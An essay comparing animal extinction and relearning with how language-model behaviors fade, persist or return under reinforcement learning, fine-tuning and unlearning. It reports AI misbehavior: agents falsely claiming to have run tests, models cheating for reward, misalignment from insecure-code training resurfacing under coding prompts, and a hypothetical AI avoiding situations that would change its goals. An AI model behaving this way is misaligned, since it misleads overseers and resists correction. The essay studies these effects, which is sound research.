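If the company stops training its chatbot on conversations and trains it only on mathematics, the chatbot has no occasion to flatter anyone during training. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a local procedure that changes behavior in the situations the current model reaches. Training on mathematics therefore has no direct effect on the flattery. It can increase or reduce the flattery indirectly, because the same weights produce both the mathematics and the conversation. The chatbot is more like Skinner's breeding pigeons, which still pecked at a pattern after four years without seeing it, than like a rat in extinction.

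The other two cases need some mathematics. Consider a learner that has only two actions, the old behavior and an alternative. It produces the behavior with probability p, which rises and falls with a number called its preference for the behavior. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the standard result for learners of this kind. The expected change in the preference for an action is proportional to the action's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If the behavior earns B and the alternative earns A, the average reward is pB + (1 − p)A. The behavior exceeds this by (1 − p)(B − A), so

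expected change in preference ∝ p(1 − p)(B − A)

If the company withdraws all reward, A and B are both 0, so their difference and the expected change are also 0, and the withdrawal extinguishes nothing. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, the missing food makes the prediction error negative, and V falls on every trial.

Many training programs compare each reward with a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, but even then an equal drop in the reward for every answer does not change the learner's preferences on average. Suppose p is 0.95, every answer used to earn 1, and the baseline is still 1 when the rewards drop to 0. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) sets out the usual update rule. Under this rule, each occurrence of the behavior lowers the preference for it by 0.05 times the step size, and each occurrence of the alternative raises the preference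 for the behavior by 0.95 times the step size. The behavior is 19 times as common as the alternative, so the two effects cancel exactly.

Some other algorithms learn an estimate of how much reward each action brings and choose the action with the highest estimate. When the rewards stop, these estimates fall much as V does, and once they have all reached zero the system no longer favors the behavior. The second premise fits such systems better than it fits the methods developers commonly use for language models.

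The formula also suggests that ordinary lever-press extinction may be a case in which an alternative earns more, even though the experimenter has only taken something away. Pressing a lever takes effort, and once the food stops, grooming, resting or exploring is probably worth more to the rat. This doesn't apply to a dog that salivates at a metronome, since salivating never earned the food. Nor does a chatbot get tired of flattering people, and unless its developers penalize flattery in some way, nothing else becomes more rewarding than flattery when the reward for it ends.

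### No expected change is not the same as no change

Training with random rewards is a good test of the middle case, because no answer earns more than another on average. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave models a random reward between 0 and 1 for every answer. When they trained one version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics problems, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent within 400 steps. Its scores on general knowledge and on following instructions dropped by only two or three points. When they used 10,000 varied prompts instead, its scores on all three tests collapsed. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already strong in mathematics, improved after training with random rewards on a small set of mathematics problems.

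Clay and colleagues explain the results from narrow training by arguing that the answers a model already gives most often collect the most lucky rewards, and so become more common still. This helps only if those answers were right. In the two-action learner, however, lucky and unlucky rewards would cancel on average, so something else must favor the more common action. One candidate is the limit that practical algorithms place on the size of an update.

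Random updates can also weaken a strong disposition. If the preference for a behavior is 3, its probability is about 95 percent. A random step of 1 upward would raise the probability to 98 percent, while the same step downward would lower it to 88 percent, so the average falls to 93 percent. For the same reason, random steps slightly raise the average probability of a rare behavior. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports a simulation that fits this, in which a two-action learner with uninformative rewards came to spread its choices more evenly, but only if it started with a strong enough preference for one action. So a disposition may fade when its reward disappears, and a rare one may become more common again, without any process like extinction or recovery.

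Even these random changes disappear when a training program compares answers within a group and all of them get the same reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that this often happens when a model is confidently wrong, so the model learns nothing from the prompts where it has the most room to improve.

Developers can also fail to create a difference when they mean to. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. One agent had learned from rewards that depended only on whether its finished work passed a set of tests. The researchers put it back at points where the original model had made a particular mistake, and counted how often it made the mistake again. False claims about having run tests hardly declined, from 27 to 23 percent by one AI judge's count. Printing a binary file as text, which fills the screen with gibberish,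 increased from 4 to 22 percent. An agent that claims success without checking is sometimes right and then earns the full reward, so the training program had rewarded false claims that the developers never meant to reward.

### When an alternative earns more

If honest answers receive a reward of 1 and flattering ones receive 0, the formula gives a push against flattery of p(1 − p). The push is largest when the two are equally common and small when either is rare. The table shows how long flattery would take to decline from 99 percent if each update moved the preference by exactly this amount.

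| Probability of flattery | Push against it | Updates since it stood at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 95 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 110 |
| 10% | 0.09 | about 120 |
| 1% | 0.01 | about 215 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 1,100 |

The two-action learner barely changes for a long time, because it almost never gives the honest answer and so there is little to compare flattery with. It then changes quickly before slowing down again, whereas animals usually show a steep early fall. The final stage is also slower than under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, where every trial removes the same fraction of what is left. Here each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many updates as the one before. Mei and colleagues proved that, in this kind of training, the gap to the best policy shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of updates.

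The average push against a behavior can be small even when some individual updates are large. If flattery has a probability of 1 percent and the program samples four answers to each prompt, about 96 percent of groups contain no flattery. When the honest answers in those groups all receive the same reward, the groups change nothing. In the other 4 percent, the flattering answer stands out and the correction is substantial. So training still works against a rare behavior, but only when the behavior appears in the samples, which seldom happens.

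Tian and colleagues designed their method around this problem. They replayed an agent's earlier work up to the point just before a mistake, let the agent continue from there, and rewarded it only if it both passed the tests and avoided the mistake. At points it hadn't seen in training, the agent repeated the measured mistakes 43 to 57 percent less often on average. False claims about tests fell from 27 to 8 percent. The method requires a record of the mistake, so it can't be used on behavior that nobody has observed.

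### What happens to actions a model rarely tries

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a model has to succeed with a rare action before reinforcement learning makes that action common. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80 percent of the time, unless the lock has changed, as it occasionally does. Then only another tool, such as a hammer, works. A failed attempt looks the same either way. If 5 percent of locks have changed, an ideal player should put the chance of a changed lock at 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two, at which point the hammer becomes the better choice.

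The researchers controlled how often the original games showed a player switching in time. When about one in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts taught the models to switch in nine runs out of ten. When the figure was one in 232 or lower, the models learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those runs they kept earning rewards with the key, and training cut the small probability they had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

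The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch to the hammer and win. The chance of learning was one in ten with about ten such groups expected over a run, one in two with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. The switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions could therefore still be learned, and 15 of 20 runs learned it when the researchers gave them four or eight times as much training. The figure of 35 belongs to this game and training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so we shouldn't expect the same number for a commercial chatbot. Results from Clay and colleagues, who rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, also support the broader dependence on sampling. A model that began by producing the quotation 3.5 percent of the time ended near 100 percent, one that began at 0.5 percent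 reached only 10 percent, and one that never produced it never learned it.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied rare actions that developers would want to encourage. Applying their result to rare actions that developers want to remove is an inference, and the two cases differ. When a rare action succeeds, it becomes more common and leads to more successes, so learning can suddenly speed up. Punishing a rare action makes it less common, which leaves fewer chances to punish it and slows the correction. There is no reason to expect a threshold of 35 groups when training removes an action.

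Their models also changed in situations where they had never tried the new action. Most runs learned to switch for all nine rules the researchers tested or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying something else after a failure. An unwanted disposition that never appears in training might therefore weaken if it depends on the same learning as one that does appear, or strengthen if training rewards something related to it.

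### Avoidance and getting stuck

The closest animal parallel is dogs that go on jumping a barrier after the shocks have stopped. Like them, a model that always tries the key never gets the evidence that could change its behavior. Rare flattery is a different problem because the missing evidence is about the flattery itself, and training has no flattery to correct while the chatbot gives honest answers.

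Holding a dog in place and restarting an agent just before its mistake both force the learner into a situation that its own behavior would have prevented. The agents did better on new cases than Solomon's dogs, which jumped again as soon as the glass barrier was gone. But the agents only had to unlearn some careless habits, not an escape response learned under a very strong shock.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks a related question about people, whether they keep for life the habits they learned from rewards in childhood. Byrnes mostly favors the view that people go on learning, and that their habits come to fit whatever is rewarded now. The effects of parenting style tend to fade when children grow up, Byrnes points out, and whole societies have changed their minds about gay marriage and taken up cell phones. But childhood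 phobias and regional accents can last.

Byrnes's explanation is that life keeps "shaking the jar". People move, change jobs and fall in love, and so they try many ways of living at least briefly. If that is why habits keep changing, the argument doesn't automatically carry over to networks, because a network may go through a lot of further training without ever trying an alternative. Once developers release a model and stop updating its weights, it can't unlearn anything, whatever its users reward.

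Simple learners can also get stuck on the worse of two options. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a learner a choice between an action that always earned 1 and another that always earned 0, but set the baseline, the level against which rewards are judged, at −1. Both rewards were above the baseline, so taking either action made the learner more likely to repeat it. Between 5 and 22 percent of runs settled on the action that earned 0, and larger steps made this more common. The learner used a variant of policy-gradient training that makes very large updates after rare actions, and the paper proves that the ordinary version does better in this problem. Getting stuck therefore depends on details of the algorithm as well as on which actions the learner tries.

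In August 2025, Byrnes applied similar reasoning to hypothetical future AI systems with a brain-like design, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Byrnes has never smoked, to avoid becoming addicted, so smoking has never changed what Byrnes wants. An AI system that understood its own training could likewise avoid situations that would change its goals. That would be good if its goals were the ones its developers intended and bad if they weren't. Such a system would behave like the dog, but it would be avoiding the evidence on purpose, which neither the dog nor the two-action learner does. Byrnes also argues that constant updating isn't always better, because it teaches a system to exploit mistakes in the reward.

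### Do networks share what causes the animal effects?

The best evidence for the third premise is the mathematical match between the Rescorla-Wagner rule and gradient descent. But Rescorla-Wagner is the theory that has the most trouble explaining the animal effects. For a single signal, it can't produce spontaneous recovery, and it predicts the opposite of the partial reinforcement effect. If networks and animals had only this rule in common, we should expect networks not to show those effects.

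The match does support one kind of return, renewal. When several signals are present during extinction, the rule divides the change among them, so a tone that no longer causes fear in the chamber where extinction took place can still cause it in another. Any system that learns by spreading an error over many inputs could do the same. A chatbot might stop flattering people in the kinds of conversation that appeared in training but keep flattering them in other kinds. This would not require a memory of extinction or a sense of time, so renewal is a safer prediction for networks than spontaneous recovery.

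Anselme and Güntürkün, by contrast, explain the animal effects as evolved foraging strategies. They note that extinction looks much the same in mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, insects and molluscs, and take this as a sign of similar evolutionary pressures. A supporter of the analogy could instead argue that animals with such different brains behave alike because the effects follow from learning itself. The similarity across species doesn't show which view is right, because all these animals both evolved and can learn.

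If the effects are evolved strategies, a network won't have them just because it learns by correcting errors, but it could still acquire something similar from its training. For example, before any reinforcement learning, the models that played the chest game had learned from the recorded games to retry the key and to switch as failures accumulated, with probabilities within about two percentage points of the ideal player's. This resembles extinction, but it happens within a single game while the weights stay the same. It is evidence of how the model responds to failures in the text it is reading, not of what happens to a disposition when developers change the rewards and continue training.

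Many theories of the animal effects also require the animal to notice that a reward is missing, whether they involve frustration, memories of failure, counts of missed rewards or guesses about whether the rules have changed. In the usual training of a language model, the reward doesn't appear in the text that the model reads. The training program uses it to calculate how to change the weights, and the model doesn't need to expect or want it. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar argument in general terms. Rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognize trash and go toward it, so the result may be a system that seeks trash rather than reward and has no reason to be disappointed when the reward stops.

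Others disagree about how widely this argument applies. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. The disagreement matters because a system that predicted and pursued its reward could treat a missing reward as evidence that conditions had changed, and might try the old behavior again later. Expectation-based theories of extinction would be more relevant to such a system.

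The ABAI post warns that nothing guarantees a strict parallel between living things and AI. It proposes repeating the simplest operant experiments with AI systems to find out, for example, whether they pause after each reinforcer on a fixed-ratio schedule, as rats and pigeons do. Such experiments could run very quickly. But to test the argument about training, the experimenters would have to deliver the schedule through updates to the weights, because a language model trained on text about Skinner's pigeons might reproduce their pauses in a conversation without having learned anything from the reinforcers.

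## Behavior that fine-tuning suppresses without erasing

Researchers can test whether learning survives in a network more directly than they can in a rat, because they can save copies of the network during training, measure its internal activity and retrain each copy. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, did all of this with networks that had learned an artificial grammar and then stopped using part of it. The behavior disappeared quickly, but the learning behind it lasted far longer.

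### A grammar with some of its rules removed

The grammar starts with one hidden symbol, which turns into a pair of symbols. Each of those turns into another pair, and after four rounds there is a sequence of 16 visible symbols. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each of which could turn into any of six pairs. The six pairs are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. This grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many for a network to memorize.

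Luo and colleagues trained a small language model for a million steps to predict the next symbol. They then fine-tuned it on new sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. Nothing penalized the other three pairs, which stopped appearing. This was supervised training, with no rewards to withdraw, so it was closer to reinforcing a competing response than to extinction.

In the network's own sequences, the share of deleted rules fell from half to almost zero. The lowest rules, which link neighboring symbols, disappeared first. For a pair of neighbors, fine-tuning has to raise the probability of each kept continuation from 1/6 to 1/3 and cut that of each deleted one from 1/6 to 0. A rule higher in the tree affects the next symbol only through several further choices, so the pressure to change it is weaker. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long to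 change as the one below. The theory strictly predicts this only for the lowest level, and Luo and colleagues leave open why it also fits the others.

To find out what remained, they replaced a kept pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal activity before and after. The swap barely changed the activity, even long after the network had stopped generating the deleted rules, which means that it still treated the pairs as synonyms. When they gave it sequences written mostly with deleted rules, its predictions of a last symbol that followed the kept rules were also close to the best possible. Both results got worse only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

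### Why suppression is fast and erasure is slow

Luo and colleagues think that the behavior changes because the training data consistently push the weights in one direction, while the underlying learning wears away through noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of sequences, so it also moves the weights in ways that have nothing to do with the task. The version of gradient training they used, called Adam, makes each step about the same size, η, however steep the slope. After t steps, a weight has therefore moved about

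ηt if every step goes the same way

η√t if each step goes up or down at random

A weight needs d/η steps to move a distance d in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. The table shows the number of steps for an illustrative distance of 0.01 at the experiment's three learning rates.

| Learning rate η | Steps in a consistent direction | Steps in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | about 330 | about 110,000 |
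| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0003 | about 33 | about 1,100 |

The results fit this prediction. Tripling the learning rate made the deleted rules disappear from the network's writing about three times as fast, but made the underlying learning decay about nine times as fast. If one process had caused both changes, both should have sped up by the same factor.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues removed the consistent push by changing the loss to ignore any wrong symbol once the network rated it about 3,000 times less likely than its top choice. Use of the deleted rules then leveled off at a low rate, but the learning behind them decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

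Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the weights shrink substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this was shorter than the time the noise needed to erase the old learning, the network lost that learning sooner. Pulling the weights back toward their values before fine-tuning made the old learning last longer and, if the pull was strong enough, preserved it throughout. Neither change affected how quickly the behavior disappeared. Two developers could therefore see an unwanted behavior disappear at the same step but end up with networks that retain very different amounts of the old learning.

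This differs from the gate model of the striatum, in which a closed gate protects the old learning. The network has no gate, so training on other things gradually erodes the suppressed learning. The order of events is more like that in An and colleagues' rats, which showed signs of inhibition first and signs of erasure after repeated sessions. But the rats kept hearing the tone, whereas the deleted rules never reappeared in the network's training.

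Luo and colleagues also retrained saved copies of one network on the full grammar and counted the steps until each used the deleted rules almost normally. Copies saved soon after the suppression relearned the rules at the three higher levels much faster than a new network learned them, as animals often quickly relearn an extinguished response. The advantage shrank with further fine-tuning, until only the rules at the top level still came back faster. At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch, because the new network had no bias against those rules.

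Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, so relearning started to take longer even though the internal tests still showed no damage. Extinction trials that continued after Pavlov's dogs had stopped salivating had a similar hidden effect.

### From two languages to one

The same researchers repeated the experiment with English and French. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in one language or the other, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100. To check whether it could still process French, they compared its internal activity on French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words scrambled. That difference began to fade only after about 100 steps.

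They then resumed bilingual training from several saved copies. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onward needed far more training, nearly as much as a model that had only ever learned English. The English-only model is a better baseline than an untrained one because knowing English makes French easier to learn, so a comparison with an untrained model would have overstated the advantage of earlier French training.

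The original bilingual training took 100,000 steps, but after only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the surviving French had lost most of its benefit for relearning. A network may therefore keep a suppressed ability much longer than it shows it, yet still lose it during ordinary further training. The visible ability also faded faster than the hidden one with English and Turkish. Luo and colleagues found this difference only in some cases when they fine-tuned larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to format computer code in a single style.

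### Relearning after unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous instructions. The methods for this, known as machine unlearning, often seem to suppress the knowledge rather than erase it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these methods on networks that classify images. The researchers identified the internal features for the class each network was supposed to have forgotten, and adjusted those features while the network ran. With most methods, much of the lost ability returned.

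A very small network shows how this can happen. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to report 16 features of an input and then to stop reporting one of them. Each output is an internal score plus a constant, called the bias, with negative totals set to zero. If the score is 0.5 when the feature is present and 0 when absent, a bias of −0.6 makes the output zero in both cases, although the score still distinguishes them.

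When Samanta and colleagues trained only the network's output stage, restoring the old bias brought back much of the ability. They measured how often an input with the feature got a higher output than one without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 50 percent. Suppression reduced this to 50 percent, and restoring the bias raised it to 82 percent. When they also let the network's earlier stage change, restoring the bias left it at 50 percent, though more flexible tests of the internal activity could still find traces of the feature.

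Training the other 15 outputs caused some of this loss. They shared internal space with the suppressed feature, so the feature's signal interfered with them, and training weakened that signal even when the loss function excluded the feature's own output. This is a second way for a network to lose old learning, and it doesn't depend on noise. How long suppressed learning lasts may therefore depend on whether it interferes with what the network is still learning to do.

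Researchers often test whether knowledge survives in a language model by seeing how easily it comes back. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a test on a model that had gone through unlearning for 18 concepts. The experimenters fine-tuned it on paragraphs about each concept that left out the answers to the test questions. They reasoned that any improvement on those questions shows that the knowledge was still there. That may be too strong, since a paragraph about a subject can help a model work out an answer that the paragraph doesn't contain.

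*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a better comparison, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Ideally, harmless further training should not produce the unwanted content in that model. If the same training does restore the content in a model that went through unlearning, that is good evidence that something survived the unlearning. Retraining a large language model is expensive, so this comparison is much easier in small experiments.

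*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that even unrelated training can undo unlearning in small networks that had learned logical clauses. During recovery, the weights moved in a direction that almost entirely reversed the change made by unlearning. Unlearning often moves the weights only a short distance, so any small disturbance might bring an old clause back, but a random one would not usually reverse the change this way. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, the further training kept favoring the replacement rules, so it would not be expected to restore the old ones.

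### Drifting back toward earlier behavior

A fine-tuned model can also return to its earlier behavior. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes a theory by Ji and colleagues that attributes this to the amount of training data. Developers train a model on vastly more text before fine-tuning than during it, so the earlier training should influence its behavior more strongly. The theory predicts that a model will resist changes to its original behavior and that the further it has moved from that behavior, the more quickly it will return.

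In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained some models on safe answers to harmful requests and then on unsafe ones, and trained others in the reverse order. During the second stage, both groups quickly returned to about where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted.

Their explanation doesn't require a special attachment to the original training. Let S be the probability of a good answer. In the simplest version of their theory, the change in S at each step is proportional to

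S(1 − S) × (pull of the new data − Sc + (1 − S)d)

Here c measures how concentrated the model's good answers are on the same words, and d measures the same for its bad answers. A model that always opens with the same word has a concentration of 1 at that point, and one that chooses equally among ten words has 0.1. The terms with c and d arise because supervised training raises the probability of the training data and lowers that of whatever the model currently says.

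Suppose S is 0.9 and d is 0.1. The last two terms add up to −0.89 if the good answers all open the same way, but only −0.08 if they have ten equally likely openings. Training on uniform answers should therefore be easier to reverse. In experiments with four sets of safety data, models trained on more uniform answers did lose their safe behavior faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

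But the formula does not include the model's original behavior. If c and d are equal, the last two terms push S toward one half, whatever its value was before fine-tuning. A return to the original behavior therefore also depends on the new data and on how training on one prompt affects the model's answers to others, which this simple version leaves out. Huang and colleagues did not measure these forces directly, so their results are consistent with the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

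Their last experiment is closer to rapid reacquisition in animals. They trained models on one kind of behavior, reversed it, and then trained on the first kind again. They started the third stage from copies whose measured behavior was about the same as before the first stage. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned. When models had first learned bad behavior and then had it corrected, a few steps of retraining fully restored it.

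This is better evidence than fast relearning alone because the models had returned to their original rate of the behavior. A head start on that measure can't explain the difference, though it might in an animal. But the third stage used the same kind of data as the first, so the models may have retained familiarity with its wording as well as a disposition to behave in a certain way.

### Misbehavior that returns with the right prompt

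A model's old behavior can also reappear without further training if the prompt resembles its earlier training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave much more broadly, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether training such a model on good examples afterwards corrects this.

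Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They tested the questions alone and with a prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python.

After 10,000 good examples, the models gave almost no bad answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of their answers were bad, about ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers. That 0.41 percent is about ten bad answers out of 2,400 from three separately trained models. Two of the eight questions accounted for the effect in the model that Dubiński and colleagues examined in detail.

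The good examples had therefore removed nearly all the misbehavior, even in the coding format. By comparison, in earlier work on GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, bad answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompt resembled the code. The small remainder is hard to dismiss because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a different set of good examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 still misbehaved with the coding prompt after training on about 43,000 good examples.

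This only partly resembles renewal, in which a rat that has lost its fear of a tone in one chamber is afraid of it again in another. During extinction, the rat heard the tone without the shock. The models' good examples were ordinary conversations, so retraining never showed them the original cue, a programming task, paired with secure code. A closer match to renewal would retrain a model on secure answers to the same programming tasks in one setting, then test it on those tasks in another. The experiment mainly shows that good behavior learned in conversations did not carry over completely to prompts that look like code.

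Luo and colleagues found no such return in their grammar. When they gave a fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, it completed the sequence almost entirely with kept rules. The original training may explain the difference. The grammar chose each rule independently, so a deleted rule early in a sequence had never been a sign that more would follow. In the insecure-code data, programming tasks always came with bad answers, so the format could become a signal for them.

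Mixing good and bad training data makes this dependence on the prompt stronger. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20 percent insecure code, it gave bad answers 22.3 percent of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4 percent of the time without it. The model had learned to behave differently in two situations, like an animal that learns that one signal means food and another doesn't. Because it saw both kinds of example from the start, there was no earlier, general misbehavior for the good examples to extinguish.

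These experiments didn't use rewards either, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a related experiment by MacDiarmid and others that did. MacDiarmid's team took models that had learned to cheat for reward and trained them with human feedback on chat-like prompts. The models stopped misbehaving in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the misbehavior remained in some tests where they acted as agents. Here too, the corrective training mostly didn't cover the situations where the misbehavior persisted.

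### The goblin habit

A commercial example involves a reward that developers did remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company later traced the habit to the training of an optional personality called Nerdy, in which a reward meant to encourage playful language also favored answers that mentioned creatures.

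By the time of GPT-5.4, only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy prompt, but they contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin mentions without that prompt rose by almost the same proportion as mentions with it, from a much lower level.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. We would expect that drop even if the model's weights hadn't changed, because a prompt that produced two-thirds of the mentions was gone. We can tell from the drop that the habit depended on the prompt, just as a rat's fear can depend on the chamber, but not whether the model was losing the habit.

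OpenAI removed the reward, which resembles extinction, but it also filtered creature words out of the training data, so any later decline in those words would have at least two possible causes. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after these changes. GPT-5.5 isn't such a model, because its training began before anyone had found the cause of the behavior.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. Those examples taught the model to use such words again, so the increase doesn't show that the habit outlived its reinforcement. Similarly, a rat that keeps pressing a lever while a second dispenser still delivers pellets hasn't shown resistance to extinction.

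OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also banned mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction. This is a very simple form of suppression, since the instruction changes what the model says without changing its weights.

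The goblins therefore don't clearly show that a habit persists without reinforcement. To test that, developers would have to take a single model with the habit, continue training it without the reward or any creature words in the data, and count how often it mentions goblins, using the same prompts throughout.

### A shortcut that became harder to reverse

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) had more control over when the reward changed. Xu used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The model could often earn the reward by using the wording of the question or individual frames, without following the order of events. To measure this shortcut, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same.

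At first, about 75 to 78 percent of answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. In two separate runs, the figure jumped to about 91 percent between roughly the 16th and 24th training steps. Xu then took copies of the model from before, during and after the jump and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty for correct answers that didn't change after shuffling.

| When the penalty began | Answers unchanged by shuffling |
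|---|---|
| Before the jump | 60% by the end |
| During the jump | about 74–78% |
| After the jump | about 78–88% throughout |

The same penalty worked less well once the shortcut was established. Part of the gap arose because the late copy started about 15 percentage points higher. Ordinary reward training could also make the late copy change more slowly. In the two-action learner, the push against a behavior is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.18 when the behavior's probability p is 77 percent and 0.08 when it is 91 percent. The percentage of unchanged answers isn't exactly such a probability, but the comparison suggests that the late copy may only have needed more time.

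Another of Xu's runs supports this. With the penalty in place from the start, the shortcut still rose to about 89 percent, but fell to about 67 percent by the end of 150 steps. Xu calls the difference between forming and reversing the shortcut "hysteresis-like", but notes that the experiment doesn't establish that the model's history changed its response to the same penalty.

The penalty may also have taught the model to give wrong answers. A correct answer in the right format earned 1, but the penalty reduced this to 0 if shuffling the video left the answer unchanged. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, so the model could earn more by answering wrongly than by using the shortcut to answer correctly. Its accuracy leveled off at about 61 percent in the 150-step run, compared with 82 percent in a separate run without the penalty. Xu attributes the gap mainly to the loss of correct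 answers that had depended on the shortcut, but this difference in rewards could explain some of it.

All these runs used one model. The penalty made the shortcut worse than its alternatives instead of only ending its reward, so the runs are closer to punishment than to extinction. Continuing the late penalty for several hundred steps would show whether the established shortcut resists correction permanently or only takes longer to remove.

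## Delayed return and intermittent reward in networks

A rat's brain keeps changing while the rat waits in its home cage, but a network's weights change only when a program updates them. If a company saves a copy of its chatbot and asks it the same questions a year later, the copy gives each answer with the same probability as before. A delay can therefore matter only if developers train the model on other things in the meantime or if its inputs change, such as when users start asking about new subjects.

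Weight decay is the closest thing in a network to fading with time. But it shrinks positive and negative weights by the same fraction, while the two-process account of spontaneous recovery requires inhibition to fade faster than excitation. Paskewitz and colleagues note that ordinary weight decay produces no recovery in models like theirs. A deep network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights, so this argument doesn't rule out recovery there, but it gives no reason to expect recovery either.

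### Associations that form while a model reads

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. If a prompt says that a project's code name is Falcon, the model can use the name a few lines later. In a design called linear attention, the model stores such associations in a table of numbers, S, which it updates with every item it reads. Each item has a key, k, which works like a signal, and a value, v, which works like an outcome. In a version called DeltaNet, the update is

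change in S = β × kᵀ(v − kS)

Here kS is what the table currently returns for that key, so the bracketed term is a prediction error, and β sets how much the model learns from it. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that this is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Simpler linear attention adds each new association without calculating an error, and a version called RetNet also lets everything in the table fade.

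These designs handle extinction differently. When a learned signal appears with no outcome, simple linear attention adds nothing, so the association stays. RetNet's associations all fade at the same rate, whichever signal appears. DeltaNet weakens the association of the signal that appeared. In small trained one-layer models, unreinforced presentations removed 96 percent of the response under DeltaNet's rule, 1 percent under RetNet's and none under simple linear attention's.

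Qiao also proved that, in a single table, the response to an extinguished signal can't come back if the keys of later items don't overlap with the signal's key. Each update changes the response in proportion to that overlap, so when the overlap is zero, the response stays where it is, except in RetNet, where it shrinks. The proof doesn't cover overlapping items or models with several layers.

Qiao therefore tested 60 trained models with one or two layers, varying the number of other items between extinction and the test. The largest average rise in any setting was 0.29 percent of the original response. In some of these models, the response had never extinguished, so it couldn't recover. DeltaNet's response had extinguished, but it didn't rise on average in any of the four settings.

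An earlier version of the test seemed to show recovery of about 8 percent in two-layer DeltaNet models. The recovery disappeared when Qiao kept the test items within the range of positions used in training and compared the extinguished signal with one the models had never seen. The comparison was needed because the models tended to give the recent outcome in response to any signal.

DeltaNet's rule also shows no fast relearning. After extinction, one new pairing increased the response only 1.06 times as much as it did for a new signal. Extinction here erases the learned association, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies for a single signal.

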